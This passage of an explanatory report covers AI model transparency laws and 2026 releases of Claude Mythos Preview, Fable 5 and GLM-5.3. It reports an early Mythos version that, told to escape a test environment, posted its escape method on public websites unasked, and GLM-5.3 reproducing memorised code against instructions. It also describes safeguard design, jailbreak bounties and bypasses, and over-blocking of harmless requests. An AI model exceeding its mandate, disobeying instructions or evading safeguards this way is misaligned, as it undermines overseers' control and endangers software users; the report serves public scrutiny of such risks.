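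Waiting lets developers learn from early users and may prevent mistakes in a rushed card, but they can also publish the card on release day and correct it later. Google revised its Gemini 2.5 Pro card in April and again in May. It also had time before the release to prepare benchmark scores that made the model look good.

A model card published on release day comes too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release the model, and their objections are of little use once the weights are public. To give outsiders a say, a developer would have to publish the card earlier or let independent testers see the model first. A developer can also publish a card without a general release, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

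### From promises to legal duties

California was the first US state to make the promise a legal requirement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "transparency report" before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts if it contains the required information.

The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish its own contact details and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must publish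 a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with a new state office or pay $1,000 for each day late (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

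The European Union relies on its AI Act and a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show compliance with the Act. Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form, which covers much of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, including the model's size and the computing used to train it. They do not have to publish the form, but authorities can request it, and companies that build on the model receive parts of it. For the most capable models, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a full safety report. According to the passages that METR (2025) quotes from the Code, they must also adopt a safety framework that describes at a high level how they assess and reduce severe risks.

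| | What the public sees | What goes only to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency report by the day of release; large developers' frameworks and risk summaries | Large developers' summaries of risks from using models internally, usually every three months; critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Transparency report by the day of release; large developers' frameworks; a list of developers that have registered | Developers' contact details; safety incidents within 72 hours |
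| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and safety reports, where needed to assess or reduce severe risks | Full safety reports; the Model Documentation Form, on request |

Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. It takes effect in 2027 and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company did what it described, which publishing on time does not ensure.

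Under California's rules, waiting six weeks after release to publish a model card would be illegal for any model above the computing threshold. OpenAI could no longer exempt a model because a better one existed, since the threshold does not depend on how a model compares with others. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have covered it.

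A company might still benefit slightly from labeling a release "experimental," as Google did. Under the California law, giving outsiders access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception clearly covers a developer that sends an unfinished model to a few testers. It would be much harder to apply to a free app with hundreds of millions of users, though Google did say that it wanted their feedback.

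The law is also narrower than the White House promise because its risk summaries cover only catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies do not have to report on fairness or bias, the original subject of model cards. They may also remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security if they describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

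### Cards in 2026

The new duties have affected what companies write. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, which include reporting on models. xAI, which had published no model card before Grok 4, issued cards for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, Grok 4.20 in April 2026 and Grok 4.5 in July.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) opens with the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, in almost the same words as California's list. It gives no release date for the model, which is also on the list, though xAI may have published the date elsewhere on its website. The card is dated 7 April and describes the model as already public. That could mean that xAI was late again, or that it wrote the sentence for publication on launch day.

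Published figures also let outsiders check a developer's conclusions. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI concluded that the model did not pose significantly more risk than its earlier models. On AgentDojo, a test of whether malicious material can hijack a model while it works, attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in the Grok 4 card. On a test of harmful tasks, the share that the model carried out or agreed to rose from 14 to 30 per cent. xAI left Grok 4's results out of this table, although it included them in the card's other tables of results. It may have run the tests under different conditions, and it acknowledged that the new model was more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. Still, comparing the two cards gives readers good reason to question xAI's conclusion.

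Meta, by contrast, released Muse Spark Open with a model card in October 2026, although the full evaluation report was still to come. California's law permits publishing the full report later if the required summaries are ready on the day of release.

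## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in 2026: restricted access and a split release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations got access for defensive work. In June, Anthropic released a successor to the public with new restrictions. Three days later, a US government order led the company to shut the successor down worldwide for nearly three weeks.

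### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives this as the main reason for limiting access.

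Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The company judged those risks to be low, so it could have put the model on sale without breaking the policy. Restricting access was the decision-makers' choice, and a less cautious team could have chosen otherwise.

The jump in ability shows in a test where each model gets a set of crashes from an old version of Firefox and tries to turn one into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported in June, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8 per cent of trials. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, so the model would probably do worse against a fully protected browser.

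METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, as did other groups that Anthropic did not name. In one set of outside tests, an early version became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The network had no active defences. The model could not complete a similar attack on simulated industrial equipment, or find a new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date test environment.

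The testers warned that these results were a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could process. Mythos Preview later completed UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some of the danger came from the model's own behaviour, and choosing trustworthy users does little to reduce that risk. During a test, Anthropic told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. Anthropic thought the final version was much better behaved, but still urged partners not to use it where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage.

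### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

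The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block requests about hacking, because proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw is a normal part of a defender's work.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By 22 May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

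Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published enough detail to show how many of the findings proved valid.

| High or critical flaws in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
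| Checked flaws that were real and also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 include unchecked flaws, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent rate to all 6,202 flaws and expected nearly 3,900 to be confirmed as serious. This estimate is reasonable if the checked flaws were typical, but too high if the checkers began with the most convincing ones. Anthropic gave no similar breakdown for the partners' 10,000.

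Maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Many had received their reports only recently, and a patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The model had made finding flaws much faster without speeding up the volunteers who fix them, and a head start helps defenders little until people install the patches.

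On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released a model of this class to everyone and said its safeguards were strong enough. Testing must have been well under way on 2 June, so either the first statement was very cautious or the second somewhat overstated the safeguards' strength.

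### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but differ in their safeguards.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at launch | About 50 organisations | The public | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| Risky cybersecurity requests | Monitored but answered | Passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 | Answered |
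| Working attacks in the Firefox test | 70.8% | About the same as Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8% | 88.4% |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125, after the free credits | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

Fable 5 also passes on most requests about biology and chemistry. Part of Anthropic's concern came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. With Mythos 5's help, two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to establish much, but the result suggested that the model could substitute for scarce expertise, which might also help someone design a weapon.

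Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a separate programme that would give selected biology researchers the model with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Anthropic can offer such combinations without training a new model for each group.

### How Fable 5 hands over a request

The system for cybersecurity works in four steps:

1. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal calculations in every conversation.
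2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation. The two verdicts together determine whether Fable 5 may continue.
3. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered.
4. In other companies' software, the default is a refusal with a reason. The software's developer can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

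The system sometimes needs many turns to detect an attack. In one test of whether models could build attacks on the Chrome browser's code, it flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

Opus 4.8 may still answer a request that Fable 5 has handed over. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that tried to get help with simple hacking tasks, and the attacker succeeded on 57 per cent of them with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. The handover protects mainly because Opus 4.8 is much worse at difficult attacks.

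Anthropic deliberately set the system to block some requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. After the launch, it published a list of what Fable 5 should and should not block.

| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Authorised break-in tests; building an attack to prove that a flaw is serious | Block |
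| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; studying logs after an attack | Allow, though some get blocked by mistake |

### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It did not say how many of those interventions were mistakes, but probably most of them interrupted sessions that were not malicious. If 1 session in 1,000 were malicious and the system caught every one, a 5 per cent rate would still mean that 49 of every 50 interrupted sessions were harmless.

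Individual users may also be far from the average. A novelist might never see Opus 4.8, while a chemist would see it most of the time. Security professionals lose access to some of the model's most useful skills unless they can get into a programme for verified users. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Fortune that some harmless requests would be blocked at first, and that the company wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could.

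Business customers also gave up some privacy, because Anthropic now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data.

These costs have fallen somewhat since June. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1, the next version, to look for flaws in software.

### The bug bounty

Before the launch, Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan offered rewards to anyone who could get past the cybersecurity safeguards. By 5 June, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Only two people found jailbreaks that worked on even one task, and in both cases the task was fairly simple.

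That number is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic estimated that the attempts took about 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick variations on the same idea. The public competitors also attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5. A private competition did use Fable 5, and all 2,000 attempts failed. Competitors in both had no API access, which made attacks harder to automate, and they could not go back a step after being blocked, which a real attacker might do.

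Experts with more time and better access did find weaknesses. UK AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The firm Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to complete the Firefox task, again on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards.

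Anthropic had expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts, and these results roughly fit that expectation. Anthropic could still repair Fable 5 after launch, but it released the model to the public while UK AISI was still running the most informative test.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter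 came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality at once, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. All of them could produce the same demonstration, and many could find the same flaws.

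If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The government may have worried more about what a similar bypass might allow next than about this one. The order came without a detailed public explanation, so outsiders could not judge whether that worry was reasonable.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but produced more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while other partners had to wait longer. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

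In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The United States had no general requirement for such approval. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also called for a transparent process, set out in law, that would apply equally to all leading developers.

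### What users lost in June

The shutdown demonstrated the main safety advantage of a closed model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere, changed its safeguards and brought it back in 19 days, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

The same control is a risk for users. A company that had rebuilt its software around Fable 5 in the three days after launch lost the model on a Friday evening through no fault of its own. It could switch to Opus 4.8, but might get worse results. Defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 lost it too, although the order was meant to protect national security.

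Foreign customers have particular reason to worry because the order singled them out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. A hospital outside the United States might reasonably keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if it is less capable.

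The episode also prompted Anthropic to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale adds up scores for how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably have been rated at that level.

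A shared scale could prevent another abrupt shutdown over a minor fault, but a company whose product depends on the score should not be the only one to apply the scale. The score also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

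### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 models in these weeks, starting with a limited preview before a general release in July. The preview delayed access for most people, while Anthropic's split gave the public most of the model's abilities immediately but restricted the rest indefinitely. OpenAI combined the two approaches, since it planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities for trusted defenders even after the general release.

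The safeguards were also similar. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as the company's earlier ones, but caused some disruption for harmless users. ChatGPT users could choose to retry a blocked request with a weaker model, whereas Anthropic's apps switched to one automatically.

OpenAI argued that broad access would help defenders because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at using them in real attacks. That argument would be much weaker for Mythos 5, which turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in most trials.

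Unlike with GPT-5.6, UK AISI had found no universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks on Fable 5 when the model came out. It warned against using this result to compare the strength of the two models' safeguards, because it had little time to test Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

### Who got protection, and who profited

Anthropic alone decided which organisations to help first, and most of the named partners were very large companies that could already afford good security. Its defence is that their software is so widely used that a repair to Windows or Linux also protects people outside Project Glasswing. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people.

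This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out organisations whose software nobody else uses. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but by June it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200. It suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. In October, it opened a larger programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

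Restricting the model also helped Anthropic commercially, by bringing many of the largest technology companies closer to it and attracting the kind of publicity that critics had accused OpenAI of seeking with GPT-2. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the launch a departure from how companies had released their leading closed models.

Some of Fable 5's restrictions helped Anthropic more directly. Fable 5 hands suspected distillation attempts and requests for help with building advanced AI to an Opus model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it at first gave worse answers to requests about building advanced AI, but Anthropic switched these to Opus within two days of the launch. Anthropic says it fears that competitors would build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, but safety and competitive motives overlap here, as they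 do at OpenAI.

The case against a purely commercial motive is that Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for two months and gave away much of its use. A company interested only in revenue would probably have sold it more widely.

### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws it had found without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Once a flaw has been repaired, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. People still have to examine the flaw itself to judge how serious it was.

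The central claim about Mythos Preview's abilities has good outside support. Security firms confirmed more than 1,000 serious flaws, Mozilla fixed hundreds, and UK AISI ran its own simulated attacks. Claims about the safeguards depend more on Anthropic, which chose most of the tasks and often gave testers a substitute model.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results relied on internal tests or on settings that outsiders could not use. Simula also found this to be common in the industry, and thought Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google on some points. The card's length is another obstacle to outside review. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such documents, counted 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and admitted to skipping parts. METR, which had more access than most, later found Anthropic's risk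 report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

A closed release also depends on the developer's security. A draft post about Mythos leaked before the April announcement because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic protects its model weights far better than its draft posts, but it wrote in June that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

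### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable abilities, came out later in 2026. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore only delay attackers' access to such abilities, much as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had done.

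However, defenders could do more with this delay than with the one in 2019. Glasswing's partners had specific flaws to repair, and a flaw they repaired in May would stay repaired whichever models came out in the autumn. The delay's value depends on how many repairs reached users before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's count of 75 patches for 530 reported flaws came too early to show this, but it suggests that a few more months of restricted access would have been useful mainly if maintainers had also received more help.

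## GLM-5.3 in 2026: open weights released after a two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, the Beijing company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a language model with 753 billion parameters, and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held back the weights for more safety work, which it expected to take about two weeks, and published them after 11 days. In April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release because it had similar skills.

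### GLM-5.2, the starting point

Z.AI had released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June without publishing any results on hacking or safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then downloaded the weights and ran its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

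One of the tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no malicious wording. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, and warned that its results showed only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

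GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI attributes every improvement to post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. That practice may have worked better than Z.AI expected.

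GLM-5.2 looks riskier in hindsight, because Z.AI later more than doubled its ExploitBench score with extra training alone. Anyone could download the GLM-5.2 weights from June, so another group with enough money and skill might have achieved part of that gain. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for this kind of hidden potential by fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

### Eleven days of restricted access

During the delay, Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that initially limited the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

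Z.AI had already tried GLM-5.3 on real software with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The company reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) rates 1,097 of these as medium to high severity. Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical, so the number of serious flaws is unclear.

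The partners had eleven days, which gave them some time to test the model but little time for repairs. The flaws that Mythos Preview found had taken two weeks on average to patch. At that pace, a maintainer who first heard of a flaw on 14 August would still have been working on it when the weights came out.

The model card contains no safety test results and no criteria for release, so readers cannot tell what finding would have made Z.AI wait longer. It also reports no worst-case test of the kind that Z.AI's joint framework with Concordia AI called for in November. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, notes that the weights arrived three days before Z.AI's deadline. The early release may mean that the safety work had gone well, or that the decision never depended on it.

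### Scores and licence

The card does give detailed capability results.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on V8, with credit for partial success | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, longer time limit | Build working attacks (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

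News reports often led with GLM-5.3's CyberGym score. It solved about 11 more of the 1,507 tasks than Fable 5 in a single run, a difference too small to show that either model is better. On the two tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored far above its predecessor but well below the American models.

Z.AI also published its test settings, including the number of tasks, the time limits and the websites the model could reach. These help others repeat the tests and see where comparisons are weak. For example, Z.AI adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for how fast each model writes, so they are not ordinary clock time. As noze points out, Z.AI lists only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models as having been run on that test, so the American scores presumably came from elsewhere.

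The GLM-5.3 licence lets people use, change, share and sell the model, with one extra condition. If a company sells access to the model as a service and its group has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months, it must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a particular product or only pass requests on to another host.

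This condition disqualifies GLM-5.3 as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. It does little to prevent misuse, because it applies only to the largest cloud companies, which are better able than most to monitor their customers. It may help Z.AI influence how its biggest potential competitors sell the model. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, was released under the standard MIT licence without the condition. By 2 September, it had almost five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3.

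### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called the model the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

On 29 September, Anthropic researchers published a warning about the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). If the attempts were independent, chance could easily account for the difference, so the two models were about equal on this test. Anthropic and other outside testers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

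Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion about GLM-5.3's abilities. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, it had reported that advanced attack-building skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, with one attempt of up to 300 exchanges per task. The model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) traces the problem to 32 of the 41 tasks, in which GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. The institute changed three settings, mainly those controlling how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8.

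| Tester | GLM-5.3's score out of 16 | How the tester counted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, August | About 8.7 | Combined results from three rounds |
| CAISI, September | About 9.8 | Best of three |
| Japan's institute, first try | 0.61 | One |
| Japan's institute, after the changes | 8.34 | One |

The high scores are fairly convincing because three testers got broadly similar results once the software worked. A less careful tester might have published the 0.61 figure and reassured people about a model that could build complete attacks. The institute estimated that all 41 tasks cost $679 in usage fees, or less than $17 each, so the cost would not have stopped many attackers.

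GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. But V8 was running on its own, without the protections of a full browser. The flaws were also public already, so descriptions of them might have been in the model's training data. The institute could not tell how much of the model's success came from recall and how much from reasoning.

In October, the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to.

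Memory of this kind would also help an attacker, since much of the world's software contains popular open-source code. It would help much less against a company's private software, so high scores on public code probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do there.

Irregular also ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives a rough comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 may nearly match Mythos Preview at one difficult step of an attack but be much worse than the newest closed models at carrying out a full attack.

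### How to measure the lag

People often describe the gap between open and closed models in months. The usual method is to test an open model, find an earlier closed model with about the same results, and count the months between their release dates.

CAISI first combines many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a model with ability *a* has odds of 10^((*a* − *d*)/400) of solving a task of difficulty *d*. The odds are even when ability equals difficulty, and ten to one, or a 91 per cent chance, when ability is 400 points higher. The method lets CAISI compare models even if it did not run the same tests on all of them, though a score based on fewer tasks is less certain.

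In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

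Other estimates range from three to eight months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity. In December, the AI writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models.

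| Estimate in 2026 | Open model | Abilities | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tested in April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | Leading open models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
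| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

Some of the disagreement comes from which abilities testers choose to measure. GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models on short hacking tasks than on long ones, so its average depends on how many of each the tester includes. UK AISI gave less weight to its result on long attacks because it had fewer of them to test with. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried to draw out their best performance.

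The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the date of measurement. Suppose a new open model comes out every three months, and each one matches closed models released four months earlier. The gap will be four months on the day of a release and nearly seven just before the next one, although nothing about the industry has changed.

Open models can also improve very unevenly. Z.AI's ExploitBench figures are 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 in June, 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 in July and 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 in August. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump, and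 within weeks GLM-5.3 roughly repeated it on ExploitBench.

A closed model can be dated from its internal use or from its announcement. Anthropic's staff were widely using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, about four and a half months (140 days) before the weights came out. The later date matters more for outside defenders, because they could not use the model before then.

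### What the lag gives defenders

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. But after defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a patch and users have to install it.

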